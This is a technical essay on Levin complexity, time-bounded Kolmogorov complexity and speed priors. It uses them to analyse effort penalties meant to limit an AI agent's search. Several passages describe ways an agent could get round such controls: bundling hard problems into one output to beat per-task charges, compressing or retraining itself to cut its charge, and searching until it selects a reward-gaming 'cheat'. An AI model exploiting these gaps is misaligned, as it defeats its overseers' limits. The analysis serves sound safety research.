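The lecture slides define the "age" of a string as the smallest value of 2^l · t over all programs that print it, where l is the program's length in bits and t is its running time, so Kt is the logarithm of the age. In the slides' illustration, a creator tosses coins to write a program and then runs it. Producing a particular program of l bits this way takes 2^l attempts on average.

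An agent that already has the 20-bit solver needs only t = 1,000 steps to get the answer, while an agent that uses Levin search may need 2.1 billion. Both print the same string, so their outputs have the same Kt of at most 30 bits. If Kt is the price, the first agent pays for a search it didn't do.

Kt therefore measures the logarithm of the time blind search would take to find an answer, and few real systems get their answers that way. Suppose an agent's program is 10 million bits long and produces a plan in a billion steps. Its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is about 10,000,030 bits, so random guessing would need around 2^10,000,030 steps to produce the program and run it. But programmers wrote the program, or a training process adjusted it, in a tiny fraction of that time, and the program then produced the plan in a billion steps.

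Charging for the Levin cost of the actual run, instead of the output's Kt, makes less difference than one might expect. Levin search is itself a program, of s bits including its checker. When it finds x in fewer than 4 · 2^(Kt(x)) steps, the Levin cost of its own run is at most s + Kt(x) + 2. The best program for x has a Levin cost of Kt(x), so blind search adds at most s + 2 bits, even if it takes millions or trillions of times as many steps.

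### The ceiling on a plan's Kt

The program that simply contains a plan and prints it limits Kt too, however hard the plan was to find. For a plan of n bits, it needs n bits for the text and roughly n steps to copy it out, so

Kt(x) ≤ n + log₂ n + c, approximately

For a 1,000-bit plan, Kt is at most about 1,010 bits plus the constant. A self-delimiting program needs up to 20 more bits to mark where the plan ends. Liu and Pass use a machine on which the program halts immediately with the string already on its tape, so their limit for an n-bit string is n + c.

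Most strings have a Kt close to the ceiling. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), the probability that a random n-bit string has a Kt of at least n − log₂ n approaches 1 as n grows. Nearly all 1,000-bit plans therefore have a Kt between about 990 bits and the ceiling.

These limits change the earlier comparison between a maximizer's plan and a quantilizer's random pick, when plans are a billion bits long. The maximizer's plan had a far lower Kolmogorov complexity only because a comparatively short program can score all the plans and print the best. That program takes at least 2^1,000,000,000 steps, which adds at least a billion bits to its length plus log running time and makes the total higher than for a program that simply prints the plan. Unless some faster program produces the best plan, the plan's Kt is close to a billion bits, like the random pick's.

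Kt thus removes the advantage of exhaustive search but doesn't put it at a disadvantage, so the maximizer and the quantilizer now have about the same Kt.

The same thing happens when the agent searches less. Suppose it goes through a list of a million plans that a short program can generate. The winner's position in the list fits in 20 bits, so its Kt is at most 20 bits, plus the length of the code that generates the list and the logarithm of the time this takes. The same bound would apply to a plan picked from the list at random. Scoring each plan might take a trillion steps, but Kt doesn't count them, because the program that prints the winner doesn't need to score anything. In Levin search, scoring is part of the checking, which Kt leaves out.

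A chess move, given the position, needed 5 bits plus some code. Listing the legal moves might take 4,000 steps, which adds log₂ 4,000, or about 12 bits, so the move's Kt is at most 17 bits plus the length of the code. This bound is the same whether a player chose the move at a glance or Shannon's machine searched every line of play to find it.

Running time also contributes almost nothing to the Kt of most strings, as Liu and Pass show with a counting argument. On their machine, the Kt of an n-bit string is at most n + c, where c is a constant. If the time term in a string's Kt is more than c + 10 bits, the program that achieves that Kt must be shorter than n − 10 bits. There are too few programs that short to produce even one in a thousand n-bit strings. So for at least 99.9% of strings, the time term is at most c + 10 bits.

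A Kt near the ceiling may still be informative if the plan is known to have a short program, because every short program for it must then be slow. Showing that a short program exists requires a separate estimate of Kolmogorov complexity, and even then we can't tell whether the agent ran one of the slow programs or copied the plan from somewhere.

### Two long searches for the price of one

A designer who charges for outputs also has to decide where one output ends and the next begins. This choice hardly matters with Kolmogorov complexity, because the complexity of a pair of n-bit strings equals the complexity of the first plus that of the second given the first, within an error of order log n. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* that this rule, known as symmetry of information, fails for Kt, and they credit the proof to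 Ronneburger (2004).

The logarithm is responsible, as an example with 1,000-bit strings shows:

- Let x be the first 1,000-bit string with a Kt of at least 1,000. A short program can find it by listing all the strings with a lower Kt, which takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, and taking the first one missing from the list.
- Let y be the first 1,000-bit string with a Kt of at least 1,000 when x is given. Finding it takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ further steps.
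- Separately, x and y cost at least 2,000 bits.
- A single program can do one search after the other. Its running time is about 2 · 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, so the pair costs about 1,001 bits, plus a short piece of code and some overhead.

An agent that submits x and then y is charged about twice as much for the same computation as one that submits them together. This gives an agent with several hard problems a reason to combine them into one large output, which would undermine any attempt to limit an agent by giving it small tasks and charging for each separately.

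### Computing Kt

Kt is computable because finding it doesn't require solving the halting problem. To find Kt(x), one can run the phases of Levin search, looking for programs that print x. In phase i, a program p that is still running after 2^(i−l(p)) steps already has a Levin cost above i, so nothing it prints later can show that Kt(x) is at most i. The search always ends because every string is printed by some program.

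This allows an overseer to prove that a string's Kt is high, which is generally impossible for Kolmogorov complexity. After phase 40, which takes at most about 2.2 trillion steps, the overseer knows whether Kt(x) is above 40 bits. But each further bit doubles the time. A typical 30-bit string takes around 2³⁵ steps, which a computer can do in minutes, while a 300-bit string takes around 10⁹³, and plans of any practical interest are much longer than 300 bits.

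Whether a much faster method exists is a well-studied question. In *Power from Random Strings*, Allender and colleagues consider the set of strings whose Kt is at least half their length. They prove that this set is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Completeness means here that one can solve any problem in EXP by asking questions about which strings belong to the set, with only a modest amount of other computation. The result holds for two kinds of reduction, as computer scientists call such methods:

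- The first uses circuits of polynomial size, with a separate circuit for each input length. If small circuits could recognize strings of high Kt, small circuits could solve every problem in EXP.
- The second allows lucky guesses, as in the definition of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If a polynomial-time algorithm could compute Kt, EXP would equal NP.

Most researchers believe that both consequences are false, but nobody has proved it, so the result is strong evidence, but not proof, that Kt is hard to compute. The same paper proves that the set is not complete under the strictest common kind of reduction, which translates each problem instance into a single question in polynomial time.

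Liu and Pass connect cryptography to how hard Kt is to compute on average over random strings. Most encryption depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Liu and Pass prove that such functions exist if and only if no fast algorithm can correctly decide whether Kt(x) is at most k on all but a small fraction of inputs. Their result uses a slightly weakened definition of one-way functions, which requires them to be hard to invert only at infinitely many input lengths.

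They obtain a different condition for algorithms that may answer "I don't know" but must otherwise be correct. Such algorithms are impossible exactly when EXP differs from BPP, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm with coin flips can solve. Deriving one form of average-case hardness from the other would yield one-way functions from a very weak assumption and prove that P differs from NP.

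The average-case results have little bearing on penalties. A random 1,000-bit string almost always has a Kt close to 1,000, so guessing 1,000 every time gives an error of a few bits. Liu and Pass link cryptography to the difficulty of removing that error, but a designer could tolerate it. The agent's plans are not random strings, however, and guessing that a plan's Kt equals its length could be wrong by almost the whole length.

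Nobody has yet proved that polynomial-time algorithms can't compute Kt. Goldberg and colleagues (2026) call this a "longstanding open problem". The strongest recent unconditional result on Kt itself is a modest one by Brandt (2024). *Lower Bounds for Levin–Kolmogorov Complexity* shows that no deterministic algorithm can decide whether Kt(x) is at most k in linear time, or in quadratic time on machines with direct access to any memory location. Brandt also notes that the known obstacles to such proofs don't apply here. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* gives one possible route to the full result, which would follow if a deterministic algorithm could learn small circuits from their outputs on chosen inputs at least slightly faster than brute force.

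Some close relatives of Kt are known to be hard to compute. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) cites a proof by Hirahara that polynomial-time algorithms can't compute the length of the shortest program under a fixed time limit, if that limit grows faster than any polynomial. Goldberg and colleagues prove an exponential lower bound for a version of Kt in which programs may guess, as long as every sequence of guesses leads either to x or to a report of failure.

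## The exchange rate between length and time

Levin's rule is only one way to combine program length with running time. A charge on both has the general form

C = |p| + f(t)

where |p| is the length of program p in bits, t is the number of steps it runs, and f converts steps into bits. Some choices of f limit an agent's search, and others barely affect it.

### Four ways to charge for time

With f(t) = log₂ t, C is the Levin cost. With f(t) = ct, every step adds the same c bits. A fixed time limit makes f zero up to the limit and infinite beyond it, so C is just the program's length if it finishes in time, and a slower program is ruled out. A hard budget also stops the run at a limit, but it doesn't penalize length or anything else within the budget.

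If a processor performs a billion steps per second, 10⁹ steps take one second and 10¹⁸ steps take about 32 years. This is what each rule adds to the charge when a run grows from 10⁹ to 10¹⁸ steps:

| Rule | Extra charge |
|---|---|
| Logarithm, log₂ t | about 30 bits |
| Linear, one bit per step | about 10¹⁸ bits |
| Fixed time limit | nothing if the limit is at least 10¹⁸; otherwise the program doesn't qualify |
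| Hard budget | nothing if the budget is at least 10¹⁸; otherwise the run stops early |

The logarithm charges the same 30 bits for going from a single step to a billion.

The complexity measure for a fixed time limit is K^t(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. (The raised t distinguishes it from Kt.) Fortnow's *Kolmogorov Complexity and Computational Complexity* lets the limit depend on the length of the output rather than the length of the program. A program of about log₂ n bits can print n zeros, but it needs at least n steps to write them.

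K^t(x) can only fall as the limit rises, because more programs qualify. *The Value of a Prompt* gives the link with Levin's measure: Kt(x) is the smallest value of K^t(x) + log₂ t over all time limits t. Replacing log₂ t with ct gives the linear version. Suppose a string has three programs worth considering:

- one of 1,000 bits that prints it in 1,000 steps;
- one of 600 bits that takes a million steps;
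- one of 580 bits that takes 10¹⁸ steps.

If only length counts, the 580-bit program has the lowest total. If the logarithm of running time is added to length, the 600-bit program has the lowest total, at 620 bits, compared with 640 for the 580-bit program and 1,010 for the 1,000-bit one. If each step instead adds one bit, the 1,000-bit program has the lowest total, at 2,000 bits.

### One bit at a time

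A linear charge runs into a problem when it applies to outputs. Printing n bits takes at least n steps, so |p| + t is more than n for every n-bit string, even a string of zeros. Fortnow credits Eric Allender with a version that avoids this by asking for one output bit at a time. The program receives a position i and has to return the i-th bit of x:

KT(x) = min { |p| + t : for every i, p returns the i-th bit of x within t steps }

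For 010101..., the program only has to check whether i is odd or even. For a string with no pattern, it can store the string and look up the bit. Allender and colleagues use a machine that can read any bit of the program by writing down its address, so a lookup in an n-bit string takes on the order of log n steps. KT is therefore never much more than n, and a program that takes much more than n steps per bit can't be the one that minimizes KT. The program that minimizes Kt may take up to about 2ⁿ steps.

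The difference between Kt and KT is large for Shannon's chess dictionary, whose 10⁴³ entries can be computed by exhaustive search. Following 10¹²⁰ variations for each entry takes about 10¹⁶³ steps in total. Kt adds only the logarithm of that number, about 540 bits, to the length of the search program, so the dictionary's Kt is low. KT adds the full number of steps needed for an entry, about 10¹²⁰. Unless some fast program plays equally well, storing the dictionary gives the lowest KT, at around 10⁴³ bits.

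Allender and colleagues also show that if x lists a function's answers for every possible input, then KT(x) and the size of the smallest circuit that computes the function are each at most roughly a fixed power of the other. A penalty based on the KT of an agent's policy (its choice of action in every situation) would therefore depend roughly on the size of the smallest circuit that could carry out the policy. It wouldn't count the computation used to find the policy.

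### Keeping the best of n plans

A small example shows how differently the logarithmic and linear charges affect search. The example is not a published finding, but its formulas for the expected best payoff are standard.

An agent scores n plans and keeps the best. Each plan's payoff is random, with an exponential distribution and an average of 1, so half of the plans pay less than 0.69 and one in a thousand pays more than 6.9. The agent fixes n in advance, whereas a sequential stopping rule would decide after each plan whether to continue. The expected payoff of the best plan is

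1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

The formula follows from treating the payoffs as the lifetimes of n light bulbs. The first failure comes after 1/n on average. Exponential lifetimes are memoryless, so the remaining bulbs are as good as new, and the next failure takes another 1/(n − 1) on average. The last bulb adds 1. *Online Pen Testing* (2022) proves the same formula by integration. For large n the sum is close to ln n + 0.577, which *Stochastic models of Jaya and semi-steady-state Jaya algorithms* (2022) uses to analyse an optimization method.

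Under a charge of λ log₂ n, doubling the number of plans always adds λ to the charge, and for large n it adds about ln 2, or 0.693, to the expected payoff. If λ is exactly ln 2, the expected payoff minus the charge starts at 1 for a single plan and falls towards 0.577 as n grows, so the agent does best to score one plan. A higher λ makes additional plans even less worthwhile. With any lower λ, each doubling eventually adds more to the expected payoff than to the charge, so the agent never has a reason to stop.

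Under a linear charge of cn, the n-th plan adds 1/n to the expected payoff and costs c. It is worth scoring as long as 1/n is greater than c, so the agent stops near n = 1/c. The table gives the expected payoff after each charge:

| Plans scored | No charge | 0.6 log₂ n | 0.7 log₂ n | 0.001 n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 4.06 | 1.06 | 0.56 | 4.03 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.51 | 0.51 | 6.49 |
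| 1 million | 14.39 | 2.43 | 0.44 | −986 |
| 1 trillion | 28.21 | 4.29 | 0.30 | about −1 billion |

An agent that looks only one plan ahead might stop too soon. At λ = 0.6, a second plan adds 0.5 to the expected payoff and 0.6 to the charge, so this agent stops at one. An agent that looks further ahead sees that 20 or more plans are better than one, and that there is no best number.

The logarithmic charge therefore either limits the agent to one plan or lets it search without limit, and the designer has to know the scale of the payoffs to set it. If the average payoff is 1.2 instead of 1, the threshold rises from 0.69 to 0.83. A designer who chose λ = 0.7 expecting the agent to score one plan would then get unlimited search. With the linear charge, the same error in the average payoff raises the number of plans scored from 1,000 to 1,200.

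The logarithm also means that the time it takes to score each plan doesn't affect how many plans the agent wants to score. If scoring each of n plans takes s steps, the charge is λ log₂(ns), or λ log₂ n + λ log₂ s, and the second term doesn't depend on n. Making plans a million times slower to score adds about 20 bits to the charge, which could change the agent's choice only by making it better to do nothing. Under a linear charge, the agent would score a millionth as many plans.

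### When payoffs are bounded or extreme

A logarithmic charge works better when payoffs have an upper limit. If payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected best of n plans is n/(n + 1), which soon gets close to 1. A charge of 0.001 log₂ n then stops the agent at about 690 plans, compared with 31 for a charge of 0.001 n.

However, a ceiling on computation can be too high to limit running time in practice. When utility lies between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.01, the earlier limit of 1/λ is 100 units of computation. That means 100 steps if the charge is linear, but 100 bits, or 2¹⁰⁰ steps (about 10³⁰), if it is logarithmic.

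Power-law payoffs are the hardest case. Suppose the chance that a plan's payoff exceeds x is 1/x^α for x ≥ 1, with α > 1 so that the average payoff is finite. *Asymptotics of the maximal radius of an L^r-optimal sequence of quantizers* (2008) derives that the expected best of n such payoffs grows in proportion to n^(1/α). *Extreme bandits* (2026) shows the same growth for a wider family of distributions that only approximately follow a power law.

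With α = 2, the average payoff is 2 and the expected best of n plans is about 1.77 √n. If λ is 100, fifty times the average payoff, two million plans have an expected best payoff of about 2,500 for a charge of about 2,100. For a trillion plans, the expected best payoff is 1.77 million and the charge is about 4,000. No value of λ limits how many plans this agent scores, because any positive power of n eventually overtakes any multiple of log n. A linear charge does limit the number, since n^(1/α) grows more slowly than n. At c = 0.001, the agent scores about 785,000 plans, and halving c quadruples that number.

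A result about a different penalty has the same pattern. When developers train a language model on human feedback, they commonly subtract from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over outputs has moved from where it started. Keeping the best of n outputs makes any given output at most n times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is at most ln n. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail completely if rewards are heavy-tailed (power laws are, but the exponential distribution is not), because the average reward can then be arbitrarily large while the KL divergence is arbitrarily small.

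The proof moves a little probability to extreme rewards. If rewards above a high level t get a total probability of c/t, the average rises by about c, however high t is. The KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises, because with heavy tails such rewards were not very rare to begin with. With light tails, a bound on the KL divergence does bound the average reward.

Heavy tails are especially worrying if they come from errors in the score. Kwa and colleagues also consider a score that adds an independent error to the true utility. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the utility's, selecting for ever higher scores ends up selecting only for error, and the expected true utility is no better than without selection. An agent that keeps searching despite a logarithmic charge may therefore be selecting for errors in its score.

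Evidence from current systems is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, networks that score a language model's answers, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also reports that widely used open-source reward models often look approximately light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts, so heavy tails had to be created artificially for its experiments. Both studies concern learned scores for text, and payoffs in the outside world, such as money, may well have heavier tails.

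### Tables, compression and learned skills

An agent can often shorten its run by lengthening its program, or the reverse, and which is worthwhile depends on the exchange rate. Suppose a task has 2²⁰ possible inputs (about a million), each answer is 16 bits long, and computing one takes a billion steps. A table of all the answers takes up about 16.8 million bits, and looking one up takes perhaps 20 steps.

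If running time is counted by its logarithm, the table saves about 26 bits of running time but adds 16.8 million bits of length, so the agent computes the answer. If each step counts as one bit, the table saves almost a billion bits on its first use, so the agent stores it. If length counts only once but the logarithm of the running time counts on every run, the table becomes worthwhile after about 656,000 runs. If the logarithm applies to the total time of all the runs, the table never becomes worthwhile, because it saves only about 26 bits no matter how many runs there are.

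Like the route planner's preparation, the 10¹⁵ or so steps needed to fill the table go uncharged if they come before the meter starts.

Compression shortens a program but adds running time. Suppose an agent's program is 10 billion bits long, compresses to 8 billion, and takes 10¹¹ steps to unpack, as many as the rest of the run. Compression then saves 2 billion bits of length and doubles the running time. The doubling adds one bit if time is counted by its logarithm, but 100 billion bits if each step counts as one bit. An agent therefore does better under the logarithm by storing itself in the most compact form it can find, even if unpacking takes far longer than the task.

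Finding the compact form takes time too. *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* proves that some strings consist of many blocks that become compressible one after another as the time allowed for compression increases. If a million bits is long enough for the theorem to apply, such a string has 500 blocks of 2,000 bits. With each longer time limit in a series, one more block can be compressed to a size of order log n, though it could not be compressed at all under the previous limit. As with K, the charge does not include this time.

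A language model can work faster when the skill it needs is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) gives the example of the fast Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing. A model might need thousands of thinking tokens to work through one. It could instead have the calculation built into its weights, or call a tool that does it in a single step.

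Achille and Soatto argue that a model with no penalty on running time can solve any task with a checkable answer by brute force, without learning anything. To find solutions faster, it must learn relevant information from its training data, at least 10 bits for a 1,024-fold speedup. They therefore recommend penalising time during training so that more information ends up in the weights.

An effort penalty on running time would presumably push in the same direction. The agent would compute less when it runs because the needed computation had already been done during training, but its plans might be no milder than before.

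### A trillion weights

The logarithmic exchange rate between length and time looks odd when applied to a large neural network. A hypothetical network with 10¹² weights of 16 bits each takes 1.6 × 10¹³ bits to store. Running it 1,000 times longer adds only log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, to the total. Removing a single weight saves 16 bits, which offsets running the network 65,536 times longer.

No value of λ makes both terms reasonable:

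- With λ = 0.01, thinking 1,000 times longer costs 0.1, a meaningful amount if utility lies between 0 and 1. But the weights then cost 160 billion.
- With λ = 10⁻¹⁴, the weights cost 0.16, but thinking 1,000 times longer costs only 10⁻¹³.

If the agent can't change its weights, the penalty for them cancels out, so a designer could use λ = 0.01 and effectively penalize only time. If the agent can edit itself or choose which model to run, λ = 0.01 gives it a very strong incentive to shrink the network and almost none to think less.

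Charging one bit per operation reverses the imbalance. If the network performs two operations per weight for each token it generates, eight tokens take 1.6 × 10¹³ operations, which adds as many bits to the charge as the program's entire length. After a few thousand tokens, length hardly matters. A designer could write the charge as |p| + k log₂ t and choose k to balance the terms. For a thousandfold increase in running time to add as much to the charge as 1% of the weights, k would have to be about 16 billion bits per doubling. Levin's theory sets k at 1 and gives no reason to choose a value that large.

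The length of the weights file is also only an upper limit on program length. If training used only self-play in a simulated game, starting from a fixed random seed, the training code reproduces the weights exactly and might be only a few million bits long. If the training took 10²⁴ steps, rerunning it adds only about 80 bits, because running time is counted by its logarithm. Storing the weights therefore adds millions of times more bits than retraining the network from scratch before every decision.

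### What could justify a rate

The best argument for counting running time logarithmically is blind search, but the search itself takes about 2^|p| · t steps, which is proportional to t. The logarithm appears only when we take the log of that total, which gives |p| + log t. *The Value of a Prompt* proves a version of this for language models. If a model repeatedly tries to reproduce a text, the median number of tokens it uses equals 2 raised to the power of a Levin-style complexity.

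Taking the logarithm doesn't change how programs rank, but it changes how much utility the agent will give up to save computation. Blind search takes about a trillion steps to find and run a program with a Levin cost of 40 bits, and about a quadrillion for one of 50 bits. At λ = 0.01, the second program's penalty is only 0.1 higher, although it takes about 1,000 times as many steps. Blind search is a good reason to rank programs by the logarithm, but that doesn't make the logarithm the right amount to subtract from utility.

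Achille and Soatto use both logarithmic and linear penalties on time. In training, they suggest subtracting a multiple of the logarithm of time from the reward. For the user of a finished model, they subtract a fixed amount per token from the value of the best answer found.

*Algorithmic statistics* (2016) mentions another reason for the logarithm. Moving a program to a different machine may add a constant number of bits to its length and multiply its running time by a constant factor. The logarithm turns that factor into a constant number of bits, so both terms shift by a constant. This is convenient for proving theorems, but it has no obvious connection to how hard an agent is optimizing.

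A server that runs 1,000 times longer uses about 1,000 times as much electricity and keeps somebody waiting 1,000 times as long, so electricity and delay both support a linear charge for running time. Neither supports adding program length to running time, though. The cost of keeping a program in memory depends on its length multiplied by the time it stays there. A deadline suggests a hard limit on running time instead of a linear charge. If a car has a tenth of a second to decide whether to brake, a slightly late answer may be worthless.

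These are all reasons to save resources, but an effort penalty is meant to reduce danger. The right rate for that depends on how danger grows with search, and two simple models imply different rates. Suppose each plan has a one-in-a-million chance of being a cheat that outscores every honest plan. Scoring 1,000 plans then carries a 0.1% risk of choosing a cheat, and scoring 10,000 carries 1%, so a linear penalty tracks the risk until it becomes large. If danger instead depends on how unusual the chosen plan is, a logarithmic penalty fits, because the best of n plans is on average in the top 1/(n + 1) of all plans, which makes it about log₂ n bits unusual.

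Mild optimization rests on the intuition that an agent needs more search to find a cheat than to find the intended plan. This implies a threshold of search below which the agent finds only the intended plan, which neither model captures exactly. If designers know roughly where the threshold is, they can rule out the cheat by setting a hard budget below it. Under a linear or logarithmic penalty, the extra search can still be worthwhile for the agent if the cheat is valuable enough.

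## Speed priors: the same cost read as a probability

In the theory of prediction, Levin's sum of program length and log running time also determines how probable an explanation is before any data come in. A predictor receives bits one at a time and guesses the next. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the sequences it might receive. To guess the bit after a string x, it compares the prior probabilities of x followed by 0 and x followed by 1.

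Solomonoff's prior, usually written M, is the algorithmic probability of x, except that the program may go on printing after x, perhaps forever:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output starts with x

In this section, "outputs x" therefore means that the output starts with x.

### Data that take too long to compute

*The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) objects that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which doesn't fit our intuitive idea of simplicity. For example, exhaustive search could fill in a dictionary of perfect chess moves after about 10¹⁶³ steps. If the search program is 10,000 bits long, M gives the dictionary a probability of at least 2^(−10,000). A typical record of 20,000 coin flips gets only about 2^(−20,000), although any computer could print it at once. M is also uncomputable, for much the same reason that Kolmogorov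 complexity is.

Schmidhuber's alternative assumes that whatever generates the data has limited computing resources. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) formalizes this by postulating that the total prior probability of all data that no method can compute within t steps is at most inversely proportional to t. If the constant of proportionality is 1, all the data that need more than a million steps have a total probability of at most one in a million.

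Schmidhuber also assumes that a program generates the data without any randomness. Solomonoff's theory requires only that the probabilities be computable, so the data can be random. Schmidhuber applies his stronger assumption to the whole universe. Contrary to mainstream physics, he expects that even radioactive decay only looks random and follows some short, fast program.

### FAST and the speed prior

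The prior comes from a procedure called FAST, which runs the phases of Levin search without the checking and writes down whatever comes out. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so Schmidhuber gives it half the weight:

S_Fast(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−i) · Σ 2^(−|p|)

The inner sum covers the programs that output x in phase i, which are those with a Levin cost of at most i. A program that outputs x in one phase therefore also does so in every later phase.

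Suppose only three programs fit the data so far, and they don't all print the same next bit. The step counts in the table include printing that bit.

| Program | Length | Steps | Next bit | Weight in M | First phase | Weight in S_Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 bits | 64 | 0 | 1/16 | 10 | 1/8,192 |
| B | 6 bits | 16 | 0 | 1/64 | 10 | 1/32,768 |
| C | 3 bits | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1/8 | 23 | 1/33,554,432 |

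Program A, for example, succeeds from phase 10 on. The weights of those phases add up to 1/512, and multiplying by 2^(−4) gives 1/8,192. Under M, the short, slow program C has more weight than the other two together, so the next bit has a 62% probability of being 1, compared with about 0.02% under S_Fast.

S_Fast(x) is also, up to a constant factor, the probability that the following coin-flipping procedure outputs x. The procedure starts with an allowance of one step. Whenever it uses up its allowance, it flips a coin and either doubles the allowance or quits. Whenever the program needs another bit, the procedure flips a coin to choose the bit and halves the allowance.

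Each bit of length therefore halves the probability twice, once because the procedure has to guess the bit and once because it needs an extra doubling to make up the lost time. Filan, Hutter and Leike prove in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) that a program's weight in S_Fast is 2^(−2|p|)/t, up to a constant factor. So Schmidhuber's prior penalizes length at twice Levin's rate.

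### Charging for length once

Filan and colleagues propose a variant that follows Levin's rule exactly:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)/t, where t is the number of steps p takes to output x

The negative logarithm of each term is

−log₂ (2^(−|p|)/t) = |p| + log₂ t

which is the Levin cost of the run. Programs A and B both have a Levin cost of 10 bits, so S_Kt gives each of them a weight of 1/1,024, whereas S_Fast gives A four times as much as B. The program with the lowest Levin cost contributes 2^(−Kt(x)), so S_Kt(x) is at least that large.

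S_Kt satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate. If no program can output certain data within t steps, every term for those data is less than 2^(−|p|)/t, and by the Kraft inequality such terms add up to at most 1/t. Slow programs also become negligible as a sequence grows longer. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n bits in n steps. All the programs that take n² steps or more to print the same bits have a combined weight of at most 2¹⁰⁰/n times that of the fast program. This ratio goes to zero as n grows, but the bound is uninformative until n exceeds 2¹⁰⁰.

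Because the postulate is worded as "at most", it doesn't fix how many bits of program length a doubling of running time counts for. A prior with t² in place of t, which adds a penalty of two bits per doubling, would also satisfy it.

### What each prior can learn

For a sequence without randomness, the number of errors S_Kt makes can't exceed the Levin cost of any program that prints the sequence. The predictor always guesses the more probable bit, so when it is wrong, the true bit had a probability of at most 1/2. Every error therefore at least halves the prior probability of the sequence so far, and that probability never falls below 2^(−Levin cost) for any such program.

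For example, suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n bits in n² steps. After a million bits its Levin cost is about 140 bits, so S_Kt has made at most 140 errors. After a trillion bits the limit is 180. For S_Fast, which counts the length twice, the limits are 240 and 280. M makes at most 100 errors, however long the sequence.

This justifies using the logarithm of running time in prediction, but not as a penalty on effort. If each step added one bit to the penalty, the limit on errors would be |p| + t. Printing n bits takes at least n steps, so a predictor could get every bit wrong without exceeding that limit. Adding two bits each time the running time doubles would still give a useful limit of 180 errors in the first million bits.

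Many sequences do involve chance, and then even a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes errors. Filan and colleagues compare S_Kt with such a predictor. Their theorem covers any source whose probabilities an algorithm can estimate, to within a constant factor, in polynomial time. A biased coin is a simple example. If L is the expected loss of the informed predictor over n bits, with each bit costing between 0 and 1, then S_Kt's expected loss exceeds it by at most

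2D + 2√(L · D)

where D grows no faster than log n. L can't be more than n, so the extra loss per bit goes to zero. S_Kt also doesn't need a time limit in advance. An earlier method by Vovk, from 1989, has to fix one particular polynomial at the start, and has no guarantee for sources that take longer.

The same proof fails for S_Fast, because S_Fast counts program length twice and random data require long programs. A program that prints 1,000 tosses of a coin with 90% heads needs about 469 bits to record the tosses. Counting them twice raises D by 469 bits, or 325 in the natural-log units the theorem uses. The informed predictor always guesses heads and expects 100 errors. The bound then allows S_Fast over 1,000 more, so it guarantees nothing for 1,000 tosses. Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast really does predict random sources worse, but they haven't proved it. Their theorem for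 S_Fast covers only sequences that a program prints in polynomial time without randomness, which is close to the case Schmidhuber had in mind.

Both speed priors do worst compared with M on sequences that take exponential time to compute. If printing n bits takes 2ⁿ steps, the time term alone is n bits, so the limit on errors is again larger than the number of predictions. M doesn't count running time, so it still makes at most |p| errors.

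### What it takes to compute them

Both speed priors are computable to any desired accuracy, unlike M. One can approximate them by running the phases of FAST and adding up the weights of the programs that output x, until the weight still missing is smaller than the allowed error.

For S_Fast, the weight missing after k phases is at most 2^(−k), so 20 phases bring it below one in a million. Filan and colleagues count every bit string as a possible program, so phase i takes i · 2^i steps and the 20 phases take about 40 million in total. For S_Kt, their bound on the missing weight is 2/(k + 1), which shrinks much more slowly. Programs longer than k bits may run for little more than k steps, and there are enough of them for their combined weight to matter. With this bound, getting below one in a million takes about two million phases, and each phase takes at least twice as long as the one before.

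The accuracy has to be relative to the probability of x, which may be tiny, so approximating S_Fast takes exponential time and approximating S_Kt takes doubly exponential time. When x comes from a polynomial-time sequence, its probability stays much higher and the approximation takes fewer phases.

| Prior | Charges for | Proven to learn | Time to approximate | Time on polynomial-time sequences |
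|---|---|---|---|---|
| S_Kt | length and log time | sources with polynomial-time probabilities | doubly exponential | exponential |
| S_Fast | length twice and log time | polynomial-time sequences without randomness | exponential | polynomial |

Neither S_Kt nor S_Fast can be computed in polynomial time for all strings. If S_Kt could be, we could use it to print, in polynomial time, a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the one S_Kt predicts. S_Kt should make few errors on a sequence that can be printed that quickly, but it would get every bit of this one wrong. The same argument works for S_Fast.

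The construction also shows that the loss in prediction is real, not just a weakness of the bounds. The opposite-bit sequence does exist when it is built with the doubly exponential algorithm instead of the impossible one. It has a fairly short program, so M makes a limited number of errors on it, while the S_Kt predictor gets every bit wrong. Every computable prior has such a sequence.

For a very small language, a computer can list all the programs. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) uses a language of five instructions. A program of ten instructions counts as 29 bits, and there are about 9.8 million such programs. The paper records a length-only weight and a time-penalized weight for every output, and uses the length-only weights as the standard for its tests of induction.

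### Whether there is more to find

A speed prior also affects how much an agent expects to gain from further computation. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, study how well past compression of a string predicts future compression. As the time limit rises, the shortest program that prints the string gets shorter, often in sudden drops. Given the drops so far, they calculate the chance of another under three priors:

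- The length prior depends only on how long the string is.
- The algorithmic prior is Solomonoff's, for programs that halt.
- The speed prior is Schmidhuber's.

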